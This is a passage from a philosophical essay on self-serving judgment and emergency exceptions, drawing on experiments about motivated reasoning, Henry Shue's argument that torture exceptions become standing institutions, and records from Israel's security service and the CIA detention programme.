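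"The Motivated Use of Moral Principles" (2009) reports experiments in which people judged whether it was right to sacrifice one man to save many others. The man was named either Tyrone Payton or Chip Ellsworth III, to suggest that he was Black or white. Liberals were more willing to accept the sacrifice when the victim was Chip, while the name made no such difference to more conservative participants. In another experiment, conservatives were more accepting of a military attack that unintentionally killed civilians when the victims were Iraqi than when they were American, and liberals showed no such difference. Each group was therefore readier to use consequentialist reasoning when it supported the result they sympathized with.

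When Uhlmann and colleagues gave the same people both versions, one after the other, liberals' first answers showed the bias and their second answers matched their first. They apparently thought the principle should apply to both men, and they hadn't noticed that the victim's name had helped them choose it. This counts against defending the difference by appealing to a history of racial injustice, since that defense would treat the two men differently.

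This is worrying for threshold deontology, because the number of lives was the same in both versions. If a victim's name can change whether people judge a hundred lives to be enough, people who agree to a threshold in the abstract may still apply it differently depending on who the victim is. We can't tell from the experiment how large the shift would be in a real decision, because participants knew that no real orchestra was in danger.

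Group loyalty also affects how people see plain facts. Babcock and colleagues recount a study by Hastorf and Cantril in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same rough football match between their colleges and counted the fouls. Students from each college counted fewer fouls by their own team than students from the other college did. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu, Clark and colleagues (2019) combined 51 experiments on politics with more than 18,000 participants and found that liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to rate information more favourably when it suited their politics.

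Education isn't much protection against motivated reasoning. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, quoted in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, says that goals can unconsciously steer careful analysis as well as quick reactions, and that some researchers have found this in expert scientists. He adds that the finding ought to humble people, unless they see it only in those they disagree with. This applies equally to people who have spent years warning about a catastrophe or mocking such warnings.

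### Drug trials and school boards

The largest body of evidence from real decisions concerns medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by the medical research organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared studies paid for by drug and device manufacturers with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if half of the other studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

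Sloppy methods didn't seem to explain it. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

Self-deception isn't the only possible explanation for this pattern. Companies may sensibly pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising. They can also, quite cynically, compare it with a weak rival or leave a bad result unpublished. The Cochrane review compared existing studies, so it couldn't separate these explanations. Each would skew the published trials that others have to rely on in favor of the company's drug.

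School pay negotiations are a smaller example. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own. Each side tended to name districts whose salaries helped its case. Autor points out that the study wasn't an experiment and that some answers may have been strategic. Choosing which districts to compare is the real-world version of choosing between equal pay and an hourly rate, and neither side has to misstate what anyone earns.

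### How much of this is really motivated?

Critics have argued since the 1970s that many of these results can be explained without assuming that people's wishes influenced their judgment. Kunda describes the original objection that people may reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions are more plausible given what they already believe.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020) that a common kind of political experiment may not show that people's wishes distort their judgment. Researchers give supporters of two parties the same evidence and often find that each side trusts it more when it favours them. But the two sides also started with different beliefs. Suppose two people read a report that a dam is cracking. One has seen ten years of clean inspections and doubts the report, while the other has seen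 water seeping through the wall and believes it. They can disagree about the quality of the evidence even if neither wants the dam to stand or fall. Randomly choosing which report people read doesn't solve the problem, because researchers can't randomly assign readers' prior beliefs.

This is a strong objection to much of the work on political identity, including many of the experiments in the 2019 review, but some later designs avoid it. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) asked people for an estimate they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. He then showed them a message that the true answer was above or below their estimate, and asked whether it came from a reliable source. Since they had considered both directions equally likely, the direction of the message gave them no reason to trust or distrust it. They still trusted messages more when these suited their party.

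The objection is weaker against the lawsuit and company-sale experiments. Researchers assigned the roles at random, so the two sides should have started with the same beliefs on average. A large gap between their later judgments must come from the role.

The bias might not come from wanting to win, though. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, and others have found that it can outlast the role that caused it, which is why Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias." Someone who has spent half an hour assembling arguments for one side may have only those arguments in mind. The flat-fee agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation too. If it is right, taking away a person's bonus won't restore their neutrality, and an unpaid campaigner who argues one side all day is in nearly the same position as a salesman.

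Later experiments have also failed to reproduce some results in this field. Di Tella and colleagues (2015) reported that people who could take more of a partner's money came to believe that more partners were behaving unfairly, which would give them an excuse to take it. A later experiment kept the main idea, changed some details and included enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. It found no self-serving bias in those beliefs. So it isn't safe to assume that people will distort any belief whenever doing so benefits them.

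Another objection is that the stakes in these experiments were tiny. A participant who got the motorcycle case badly wrong lost a dollar, and a person deciding whether to flatten a street might think harder. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy, Hall and colleagues (2023) offered people in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to standard reasoning problems. The participants took about 40% longer but did little or no better. The problems tested for ordinary errors rather than self-serving ones, so the result answers only part of the objection. Higher stakes might also make self-serving judgment worse, since a person who stands to gain a fortune from a "yes" wants that answer much more than a student who stands to gain a dollar.

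### From a motorcycle crash to a catastrophe

No experiment has put people in a situation where they believed that millions would die unless they broke a moral limit, so applying these results to such a decision is an extrapolation. It is reasonable to expect bias in the same direction, though its size is unknown. Real emergencies have the features that gave participants room for bias: unclear evidence, no agreed standard, and people who know which answer suits them before they start looking. People in emergencies also have to decide quickly, and Kunda cites experiments in which time pressure made people rely more on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes.

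Even a moderate bias could matter. The sellers' agents overvalued the company by about a quarter. If the flood engineer overestimated by the same proportion, each of her five estimates would rise from 0.5 to about 0.63, almost enough for the town to let her demolish the houses. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether a stake in the answer biases estimates of disaster as much as it biases company valuations.

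The experiments say very little about any particular person. Spamann notes that his 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students being completely unbiased. The contractor who says that the street must go may be like them, but his word is still weaker evidence than the same word from someone with nothing to gain. (Whether he should have the authority to decide is a separate matter.)

A group can also become one-sided without a stake in the answer distorting anyone's judgment. The experimenters assigned roles at random, but real people choose their jobs. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 qualified engineers believe a great flood is coming, and the region sets up an office to prepare for it. Half of the believers apply because they think the work is urgent, but only 2% of the other 900 do. That gives 50 believers and 18 others. If the office hires at random from the applicants, about three-quarters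 of its staff will have believed in the flood before they were paid anything.

Their salaries can't have caused these flood experts to expect disaster, so accusing them of being bought would be wrong. But a newspaper report that "three out of four flood experts expect disaster" would be badly misleading, since only one in ten of the qualified engineers does. Engineers who think the danger is nonsense may likewise choose to work for the developer who wants to build on the flood plain, and his experts will agree with one another just as much.

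Once believers have the job, their expectations can affect the evidence they collect. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) in which participants questioned suspects about a mock theft. The researchers told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and told others that only 20% were. Those who expected guilt were more likely to judge the suspect guilty. Interrogators also said they had pushed harder for a confession when the suspect was innocent, presumably because innocent people kept denying the theft. Outsiders who listened to the tapes judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, compared with 30% otherwise, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weak (p < .08). Nobody had paid the interrogators to believe in guilt, so the result is alarming for any proposal to let an interrogator use force on a suspect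 he feels sure about.

People also find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all of their peers share it, as *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out. In the flood office, the 18 people who doubted the flood when they applied will work every day with colleagues who don't doubt it.

The believers may still be right. They may have joined because they were the ones who surveyed the riverbed and saw what was happening to it, in which case the office has hired the best-informed engineers in the region. To find out, an outsider would need to know what the staff had seen before they applied, and what conclusions other engineers reached who studied the same riverbed but did not apply.

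## Shue's argument that emergency exceptions turn into institutions

Henry Shue, an American philosopher who has written about torture since the 1970s, argues that any torture that saves a city must rely on an existing institution, just as a flood office has paid staff before any flood. The ticking-bomb story leaves this institution out. If Shue is right, a state can't permit torture in emergencies without maintaining such an institution, which will also operate between emergencies.

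### The torturer who stands trial

Shue didn't always hold this view. In *Torture*, Shue (1978) challenged the popular argument that torture must sometimes be permissible because soldiers may sometimes kill and killing is worse than torture. He replied that a soldier in a fair fight attacks someone who can fight back, while a torturer attacks someone who is defenceless. Torture can therefore break a rule that killing in combat doesn't, even if death is the greater harm.

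Shue pointed out that a captive's defence, stopping the pain by talking, works only if he has the information and his captors can tell when he has given it all up. A captive who knows nothing has nothing to offer, and he looks much like one who is refusing to talk.

Shue nevertheless conceded that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like the ticking-bomb story, though he doubted that real cases were like it. He proposed keeping torture illegal without exception. An official who sincerely believed that torture was the least evil available would have to break the law and then justify himself in court, as a conscientious protester does. If the facts had resembled the story, Shue expected a judge to suspend the sentence.

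The law professor Oren Gross later developed a similar idea, which he called official disobedience. In *Are Torture Warrants Warranted* (2004), he opposed letting judges approve torture in advance. He thought officials facing a catastrophe might have to act outside the law, and that society should decide afterwards how to respond. *Oren Gross on Torture* (2004) summarises his conclusion that the ban should always stand, to discourage torture in all but the most extreme circumstances, but that the public could pardon or even praise an official who had been right to break it.

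Gross's scheme is a clever answer to self-serving judgment. An official who declares an emergency normally gains power, but under this scheme he also risks prison. Since he can't know beforehand whether anyone will forgive him, he has a strong reason to be sure of his facts.

The scheme depends on the official owning up. John Blackler, a former police officer in New South Wales, describes a case in which the officers didn't, and the philosopher Seumas Miller discusses it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture*. On a very hot day, a thief stole a car with a three-year-old asleep on the back seat, then abandoned it with the child still inside. The police caught him, but he denied everything. Officers beat him until he told them where the car was, and they found the child alive.

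Miller thinks the beating had a substantial moral justification. But the officers left the beating out of their statements and wrote that the thief had volunteered the location. The thief's lawyer then used this false account to plead for a lighter sentence. The officers may well have been right to beat him, but their false statements ensured that no judge would consider whether they were.

### What the storyteller adds and leaves out

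Shue (2006), in *Torture in Dreamland*, withdrew his earlier concession. His new argument has five steps:

1. The ticking-bomb story can show, at most, that torture would be right in a case exactly like the story.
2. The storyteller adds convenient features that real cases lack. Shue calls this idealization.
3. The storyteller also removes inconvenient features that real cases have. Shue calls this abstraction. The most important omission is the organisation that effective torture needs.
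4. No state can keep such an organisation for rare use.
5. A state must therefore choose between having a standing institution for torture and having none.

The idealized features are that the captors have the right man, that he promptly tells the truth, and that the case is rare and isolated. McMahan's list of ways interrogators can be wrong already casts doubt on the first two. Time pressure makes a prompt, truthful answer even less likely, because a terrorist whose bomb will explode in an hour only has to hold out for that hour or send the police to the wrong address.

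Miller replies that the police can check what the man tells them by looking for the bomb where he said it was. That helps if they have time. But if the bomb won't go off for several days, they also have time to intercept phone calls and search for his accomplices, and then torture may not be necessary.

The third feature, that the case is rare and isolated, is a prediction that the captors and their successors won't do the same next year to a suspect who is a little less clearly guilty. A government can't guarantee that, though a storyteller can simply stipulate it.

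Abstract arguments about torture leave out the people who carry it out. Someone has to know how to hurt a man badly enough to make him talk without killing him or leaving him too confused to answer. Someone also has to recognise when he is lying, and a doctor may have to keep him conscious. They need a place to work, equipment, and practice, which they can get only by working on prisoners. They also need some assurance from a lawyer, since few people would take the job if they expected to go to prison for it.

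Shue thinks it is a fantasy that a state could train such a team and then tell it to wait. Miller gives a reason when he compares social institutions to very large ocean liners, which can't change course quickly. Once torturers, their trainers and their doctors have jobs inside a police force or an army, the inertia that keeps the rest of the organisation going protects them too.

Even an honest team would make many mistakes if emergencies were rare. Suppose the team sees 100 suspects a year and only one in ten years is a real bomber. If it wrongly judges 2% of the other cases to be emergencies, it will torture about 20 people by mistake for every real bomber. If the wish to be useful raises its error rate to 5%, it will torture about 50.

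Shue's argument is also his answer to Gross, and it defeats the proposal that an official could torture illegally and then stand trial. If the official is an amateur, he will probably fail in an emergency. If he is competent, somebody has trained him for work that the state officially forbids, and his trainers have good reasons to keep him out of court.

Those five steps don't settle which option a state should choose. A threshold deontologist could accept all of them and say that saving Manhattan justifies a standing institution of torture. Shue thinks the institution would do far too much harm to be justified, but this is a further moral judgment, and some people might disagree if the bomb were large enough. Still, anyone who defends the institution has to defend all the torture it will carry out, which is much harder than defending the torture of one guilty man.

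### Where self-serving judgment enters

The first three steps don't require anyone to be biased, but bias matters to the fourth because it affects how often the staff will conclude that they are needed.

In practice, if not in law, the people who run a torture exception decide whether a captive is a ticking-bomb case and whether gentler questioning has failed. Afterwards they also report whether the torture worked. They have a stake in these judgments, because a unit that never finds an emergency has nothing to do, and one that reports that its methods don't work may lose its budget.

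Experience won't necessarily correct interrogators who make a mistake. If a captive says nothing under torture, they can conclude that he is well trained and needs more of it. If no bomb goes off, they can credit the torture and see a reason to continue. But they would get the same results if the captive were innocent and there had never been a bomb.

The staff also don't suffer for their errors as the captive does. An interrogator who wrongly releases a bomber may see the result in every newspaper, but one who tortures an innocent shopkeeper in a secret prison may never hear of it again. Even someone who wants only to protect the public could therefore lower his standard of evidence year by year.

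Shue is predicting how institutions behave, and he could be wrong. Israel and the United States both made exceptions to save lives from terrorism, and enough is on record in both countries to test his prediction.

### Israel from 1987

Israel's exception began with a commission of inquiry chaired by Moshe Landau, a former president of its Supreme Court. The government appointed the commission in 1987 after several scandals. In one of them, an army officer, Izzat Nafsu, spent more than seven years in prison for treason after General Security Service interrogators forced him to confess.

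The Landau Commission found that the service's interrogators had used physical pressure for sixteen years and had routinely lied about it in court, but it recommended against prosecuting them. It accepted that interrogators could use "a moderate measure of physical pressure" when psychological pressure failed, and it put the details in a secret annex. The commission relied on the necessity defence and the example of the ticking bomb, though it didn't require the danger to be imminent.

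Interrogators went on to use force against far more people than ticking-bomb cases could explain. In 1995 Abd al-Samad Harizat, a Palestinian detainee, died after interrogators shook him violently. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin said that interrogators had shaken 8,000 people. In 1998 the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem estimated that the security service tortured at least 850 Palestinians a year, or about 85% of those it interrogated. B'Tselem was campaigning against the practice, so its estimate needs some caution, but Rabin was defending shaking and had no obvious reason to exaggerate his figure.

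The Supreme Court's 1999 ruling ended this general permission, but individual interrogators could still raise the necessity defence. Within weeks the attorney general published guidelines on when he might decline to prosecute an interrogator who had acted out of necessity. By 2002 the service had acknowledged using exceptional methods on 90 people since the ruling.

That is roughly 30 people a year, compared with B'Tselem's earlier estimate of 850. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from the service and the other from its critics, but a fall that large would be hard to explain by different ways of counting alone. It suggests that a court can make an exception much narrower, which counts against Shue's claim that torture can't be kept rare.

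The court's scheme also relied on a judge to test the necessity defence after the fact, as Shue had proposed in 1978, but this half worked less well. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the 1999 case, counted more than 1,300 complaints to the authorities between 2001 and the early 2020s. They led to two criminal investigations and no indictments. For more than a decade, the official who first examined these complaints worked for the service itself.

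Some of the complaints may have been false, and we can't tell how many from the total. But if even a few were true, the interrogators should have had to justify themselves at trial, and none did. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to order a criminal investigation into the interrogation of Fares Tbeish, a member of Hamas, and accepted that interrogators could consult their superiors about necessity beforehand. The necessity defence had begun to work as a procedure for approving force in advance, which the judges had tried to prevent in 1999.

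### The CIA from 2001 to 2009

The American exception is much better documented. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed more than six million pages of records to produce the *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014).

On 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a serious threat. His order didn't mention interrogation. By early 2002, the agency's lawyers were discussing "a novel application of the necessity defense" that might protect officials who tortured people to save lives. They were considering whether an excuse for someone who had already acted could cover a programme that hadn't started.

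The CIA took custody of its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, after his capture in late March 2002. On 1 August, the Justice Department approved ten coercive techniques for use on him. Four months had passed since his capture, so his interrogators weren't trying to find a bomb that would explode within hours. The agency came to use techniques it called "enhanced", including waterboarding, slamming detainees against walls and keeping them awake for up to 180 hours.

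The committee's figures can be set beside the features that Shue says the storyteller adds:

| Assumption in the story | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| The captors have the right man | At least 26 of 119 known detainees didn't meet the standard in the president's order |
| He promptly tells the truth | Of 39 people known to have undergone the techniques, 7 produced no intelligence in CIA custody; several detainees invented information |
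| The case is rare and isolated | The CIA used the techniques between 2002 and November 2007, usually as soon as a detainee arrived |

Two of the 26 were in custody only because another detainee had invented information about them after undergoing the techniques. Torture can therefore produce new suspects, so an exception can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. Interrogators also used the techniques on at least 17 people without authorisation from headquarters.

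Much of the work went to two psychologists, whom Government Executive (2014) names as James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen. They had worked at an Air Force school that prepares American personnel for capture. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, neither had ever been an interrogator or knew much about al-Qaeda. They drew up the list of techniques and personally used them on some of the most important detainees. They also judged whether detainees, including some they were interrogating themselves, were psychologically fit for the techniques to continue, and helped assess whether the programme was effective.

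In 2005 they formed a company to do this work. Its CIA contract was worth more than $180 million if the agency exercised every option, and the company had received $81 million when the contract ended in 2009. The CIA also agreed in 2007 to cover the company's legal liabilities. They were very poorly placed to judge whether the method worked, because they had a financial interest in concluding that it did.

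CIA staff also had a stake in the programme, although they weren't paid on commission. Shortly before a media interview in 2005, the deputy director of the agency's Counterterrorism Center wrote to a colleague that "we either get out and sell, or we get hammered". He was worried that Congress would read bad coverage and cut the agency's powers and budget. In White House briefings, the CIA used the emergency to justify keeping the programme as an institution, warning that ending it would lead to loss of life, "possibly extensive".

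Nobody properly checked whether the techniques worked. Two senior officers from outside the Counterterrorism Center called the programme a "success" based on briefings from the people who ran it. The CIA then asked two outsiders for a broader review. One called the programme a "great success", but admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge the techniques and had relied heavily on what the staff chose to show him. The other concluded that there was no objective way to tell whether the techniques worked.

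The committee checked 20 prominent cases in which the CIA credited the techniques with stopping a plot or catching a terrorist, and found the claim fundamentally wrong in every one. In some, nothing the detainees said was connected to the success. In the others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had provided it before the techniques began.

The agency treated its own mistakes just as lopsidedly. After one wrongful detention, the inspector general recommended holding people accountable, but senior leaders took no action against the officer involved. The director preferred "accepting mistakes that over connect the dots" to mistakes in the other direction. That policy could be reasonable for deciding whom to watch, but it is frightening when used to decide whom to lock up in the dark, especially when the person who sets it will never be detained under it.

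This may have been self-deception as much as dishonesty. The National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released* (2014) accuses the CIA of lying about effectiveness to Congress, to the president and "to itself". Self-deception would fit the experiments on people with a stake in the answer, but it can't explain why managers left false claims uncorrected after some officers pointed them out, or why supervisors sometimes told staff not to put their concerns in writing.

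Under Gross's scheme, society would have had to decide whether to forgive all this. It could hardly do so without an honest account, and the people seeking forgiveness controlled the evidence. In 2005 CIA personnel destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations, shortly after the agency's lawyers had worried that Congress might find out about them. No CIA officer briefed the president on the specific techniques until April 2006, by which time interrogators had used them on 38 of the 39 people who would undergo them.

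The Senate study has its own interested parties. Democrats led it, and the programme had run under a Republican president. Reid (2014), in *CIA Oversight Report*, told the Senate that torture "has got us nothing, except a bad name". That goes further than the evidence, because the committee had found that only 7 of the 39 people produced no intelligence. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, spoke after him and explained that its staff had conducted no new interviews because a criminal investigation was under way and the CIA would not instruct its employees to be interviewed. The staff used transcripts and summaries of earlier interviews instead.

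The committee's vice chairman and five other senators signed a critique, *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014), but didn't carry out a separate investigation. One of the two psychologists dismissed the study with an obscenity when *Pay and Suffering* (Ferran and Ross, 2014) reported on his earnings.

Most of the dispute is about whether the techniques produced useful intelligence, but Shue's argument depends more on who did the work, what they earned and who assessed it. The committee took those facts from the CIA's own records. Even if the techniques had saved lives, the contractors would still have been judging methods they had a financial interest in continuing.

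The record partly supports the fourth step. The exception became a programme with staff, contracts and procedures, and the CIA kept these when the programme had little left to do. The agency took in only one new detainee in 2006 and one in 2007, yet it still had a detention and interrogation group in 2008, with contractors making up 85% of the workforce. But growth in the number of detainees slowed after 2004, so the programme didn't expand without limit.

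The programme also ended, which a strong version of Shue's argument might not predict. The committee attributes this to press leaks, legal and oversight concerns, and foreign governments that no longer wanted secret prisons on their soil. President Barack Obama then formally closed the programme by executive order soon after taking office, as the CIA (2013) acknowledged in its reply to the committee. These pressures all came from outside the programme, and there is no sign that the people running it concluded from the evidence that the emergency was over.

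### Can an exception do without an institution?

Uwe Steinhoff, a philosopher and threshold deontologist, thinks that Shue and others have concluded too much from the dangers of institutions. In the book that Fried reviews in *On the Ethics of Torture*, Steinhoff argues that torturing a guilty attacker can be self-defence. One of his examples is the film *Dirty Harry*, in which a detective steps on a kidnapper's wounded leg to find out where the victim is. The detective has no training in torture, no doctor and no special equipment.

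Steinhoff also argues that a state could legalise such acts without creating an institution. The law has long allowed people to kill in self-defence, and this has not led governments to set up departments to do the killing. He opposes institutionalised torture, so he and Shue would both oppose the CIA's use of it.

Miller is unconvinced by the comparison between torture and killing an attacker. Killing an attacker ends the threat, but torture can end it only if the victim's answer is true and comes in time. Private citizens almost never need to torture anyone to save their own lives, so a law allowing torture would in practice give permission to police officers and soldiers. When the law lets police kill to protect the public, police forces build an institution around it by recruiting and training snipers and writing procedures for them.

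The sniper is also an awkward example for Shue. A police sniper has training, equipment and legal cover, yet may go years without shooting anyone. If forces can keep snipers for rare emergencies, then not every standing capacity for violence comes to be used routinely. But snipers usually work within sight of other officers, and a killing leaves a body to explain, whereas torturers work behind closed doors on people who often survive. As Miller says, police can hide pain inflicted in a cell more easily than a corpse.

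In *Torture Warrants, Self-Defense, and Necessity*, the philosopher Fritz Allhoff prefers the necessity defence to warrants, self-defence or civil disobedience, because it allows for an extreme case while still holding the torturer accountable. This is close to what the Israeli court left in place in 1999. But the defence can hold the torturer accountable only if somebody brings the case to court. Miller adds that it is deliberately vague about what counts as a greater evil, so judges could easily favour the security services over the person they tortured.

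Critics can also say that Shue is making a slippery-slope argument, in which one act of torture may be harmless enough but will lead to others. Such arguments are often weak, because people can stop after the first step. Part of Shue's argument avoids this objection. He says that the trained team has to exist before the first competent act of torture, so the institution is a condition of that act rather than a result of it.

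The other part of the argument, that the team will then find more and more work, is a prediction that only evidence can test. The evidence from Israel before 1999 is strong, and the evidence from the CIA is more mixed. The two countries aren't a random sample, because they are famous for exceptions that went wrong. A state that tortured one terrorist, saved a town and quietly stopped might never have been noticed, although its officials would have had a strong reason to publicise the success.

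Shue's claim about training is also too strong if he means it to cover every case. The officers in New South Wales got their answer by beating the suspect, so amateurs can sometimes make a frightened thief talk. This is weaker evidence about the prisoner in the ticking-bomb scenario, a committed terrorist who expects torture and has prepared a false story.

One exception in Germany stayed narrow. In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten the kidnapper Magnus Gäfgen with severe pain unless he revealed where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy. Gäfgen told them, but he had already killed the boy. Daschner had recorded his order in the police file. A court convicted Daschner and the officer in 2004 but gave them only suspended fines. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had treated Gäfgen inhumanly and that the punishments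 were too light.

Daschner's case is close to what Shue had in mind in 1978, because an official broke the law, put it on record and stood trial. Germany didn't set up a unit to do the same thing again. But Daschner only threatened torture, so his case doesn't show that a state can torture without specialists. In fact, the officer told Gäfgen that someone specially trained to cause pain would do it.

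Similarly, the Crown commuted Dudley and Stephens's death sentences for killing a cabin boy to six months in prison, but the law still treated the killing as murder.

### When the argument applies beyond torture

Shue wrote about torture, but his reasoning could apply to other emergency permissions, such as secret surveillance, detention without trial, or the escape clauses in some AI firms' safety policies. It doesn't apply to all of them, because four conditions have to hold before one should expect an exception to become routine.

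The first is that the exception needs a standing capacity. Castaways in a lifeboat can break a moral limit with a penknife, and the crew need not stay together afterwards in case of another emergency. Listening to a whole country's telephone calls takes engineers, buildings and a budget that remain after the crisis. The test is whether people could carry out the forbidden act competently without preparation.

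Secrecy is the next condition. Suppose the flood town keeps a demolition crew for emergencies. If the crew knocks down a street and no flood comes, everyone can see the mistake, but if it worked in secret, only the crew would know how often it had been wrong. Some secrecy is unavoidable when publicity would warn an enemy, so the question is whether and how soon outsiders can see the records.

Weak accountability is a separate condition, because people can know about an abuse and still do nothing. In Israel, a thousand complaints reached the authorities over twenty years and produced no trials. Accountability is weak unless someone outside the organisation can stop the practice or punish those responsible, and has done so at least occasionally, because a power that is never used offers little protection.

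Finally, insiders must gain from using the exception. The gain may be money, as it was for the CIA's contractors, or promotion, a bigger budget or the satisfaction of having been right about the danger. Firefighters earn the same wage whether they hose down a house or demolish it to stop a fire from spreading. If a town paid them for each house they demolished, it should expect them to demolish more.

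These conditions probably don't matter equally. Police snipers meet the first one and still shoot rarely, while the CIA's programme met all four. The Israeli service kept its interrogators, its secrecy and its interest in results after 1999, yet its use of force apparently fell once the court had removed the general permission. This suggests that accountability matters most, though a handful of cases can't establish it.

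The argument is also stronger in some cases than in others. A surveillance unit that publishes its figures each year and answers to a court is less likely to drift than one that does neither, but its staff still have jobs to protect. When only one or two of the conditions hold, Shue's reasoning supports close supervision and an end date, but is too weak to show that the exception should never exist.

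## Whether an interested party may judge its own case

The two psychologists who ran CIA interrogations also helped judge whether those interrogations worked. This conflicts with an old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, which means that no one should be a judge in their own cause. Roman law contained a version of it by the sixth century. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied it to London's College of Physicians, which had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence. The college kept half of each fine, and Coke held that its officers could not be both judges and parties.

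John Locke built the maxim into a theory of government. His *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts with people who have no common authority over them, so each must punish whoever wrongs him. Locke's argument goes roughly like this:

1. These people are equals, so none of them has a greater right to judge than the others.
2. Self-love makes them partial to themselves and their friends, while anger makes them punish everyone else too harshly.
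3. Someone unjust enough to injure his neighbour will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it.
4. They therefore need a known and impartial judge with authority over both sides.

Locke applied this to kings as well, because an absolute monarch is only human and judges his subjects' complaints against him. But Locke allowed a traveller to kill a robber who attacks him, because the attack leaves no time to appeal to a judge. Once the danger has passed, the traveller has to go to court, even if the robber took everything he owned.

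In *Federalist No. 10* (1787), an essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison extended to groups the maxim that no man should judge his own case. He wrote that a man's interest would "certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity", and that a body of men was even less fit to be judge and party at once. But Madison saw that legislatures can't avoid this. When they pass laws about private debts, the creditors and debtors among their members are voting on their own case. He hoped that a large republic would contain so many competing interests that none could easily get its way.

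### Unreliable judges and unfair ones

One reason for the maxim is that interested judges are unreliable. Esenberg's *If You Speak Up, Must You Stand Down* cites Deuteronomy's warning to judges that a gift blinds even the wise, and experiments on people with a stake in the answer largely support that warning.

The maxim also protects the people who bear the risk. If the contractor in the flood town demolishes a street, he earns a fee and the owners lose their homes. The owners can reasonably object to his deciding how much evidence is enough, since he gains from a low standard and they suffer from his mistakes. Flanagan (2007) says in *Scalia, Hamdan and the Principles of Subject Matter Recusal* that the idea of a partial judge "immediately grates on our sense of fairness".

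The unfairness remains even if the judge is right. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords reviewed a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The Lords set his order aside, although they didn't believe that the shares had influenced him and they agreed with the result when they considered the merits.

Lawyers often defend such decisions by appealing to public confidence. *Administrative Law Values III* quotes the view that independence secures a tribunal's impartiality "in the perception of the public" as well as in the minds of its members. Fairness to those who bear the risk is a separate concern. If the contractor kept his fee secret, the town might still trust him, but the owners would have lost their homes on the judgment of a man who profited from it.

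If the river really is about to drown a thousand people, though, the owners' complaint that it was unfair for the contractor to decide matters much less than those deaths. The complaint is a good reason to make him show his evidence and answer to the owners afterwards, but it may not be a good enough reason to stop the demolition. It is also weaker if the contractor's own house stands in the street.

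### Why the law might forbid what morality permits

McMahan thinks, as Shue did in 1978, that the law should forbid torture without exception even though torture can be permissible in principle. If people would reliably obey the law, McMahan says, it should allow torture in the rare cases where it is morally justified. But the officials who would use such a permission "are their own judges". Some believe their unjust aims are just. Others know that their aims are unjust and will claim a justification whenever torture is convenient. Even officials with good aims will be tempted to see a justification that isn't there. In theory a state could punish everyone who misused the permission, but in practice states protect their own torturers.

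McMahan is therefore comparing whole policies, and he offers gun control as an analogy. A successful handgun ban would sometimes leave a person defenceless against an armed criminal, but it could still make people much safer overall because far fewer would ever face one. He accepts that a ban on torture will likewise sometimes leave innocent people more exposed to attack.

He also rejects the idea that one trustworthy country could allow itself to torture in narrow circumstances while denying that permission to cruel regimes. He thinks the Bush administration had already shown that the United States couldn't be trusted with it. A country that tortures also can't persuade others to stop, any more than a man eating a steak can persuade people to become vegetarians.

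The argument depends on a prediction that the wrongful torture caused by any legal permission would far outweigh the harm it prevented. The fall in the Israeli security service's use of force after 1999 fits that prediction, though it doesn't prove it. McMahan is less worried that a ban would stop interrogators from using torture when it was justified. He thinks interrogators who faced a real nuclear bomb wouldn't consult the law before acting, since people have often found torture tempting when far less was at stake.

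He is probably right about a few interrogators in a cell. But an official who wanted to quarantine a whole region by force would need help from thousands of people, many of whom might refuse an illegal order. An absolute legal ban may therefore prevent acts on that scale even when they are justified, so defenders of the ban have to show that it is still worth having.

### Who may declare a supreme emergency

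Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency, by contrast, allows an exception, which political leaders apply. They may attack enemy civilians if a moral catastrophe, such as the extermination or enslavement of a people, is imminent and they have no other hope of preventing it. Bertram (2005), in *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, notes that Walzer thought Britain's bombing of German cities was justified only until early 1942. But according to Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Britain kept bombing civilians almost to the end of the war, although it had long been obvious that Germany wouldn't win. The leaders who used the exception kept using it after the emergency had passed, as one would expect from Shue's argument.

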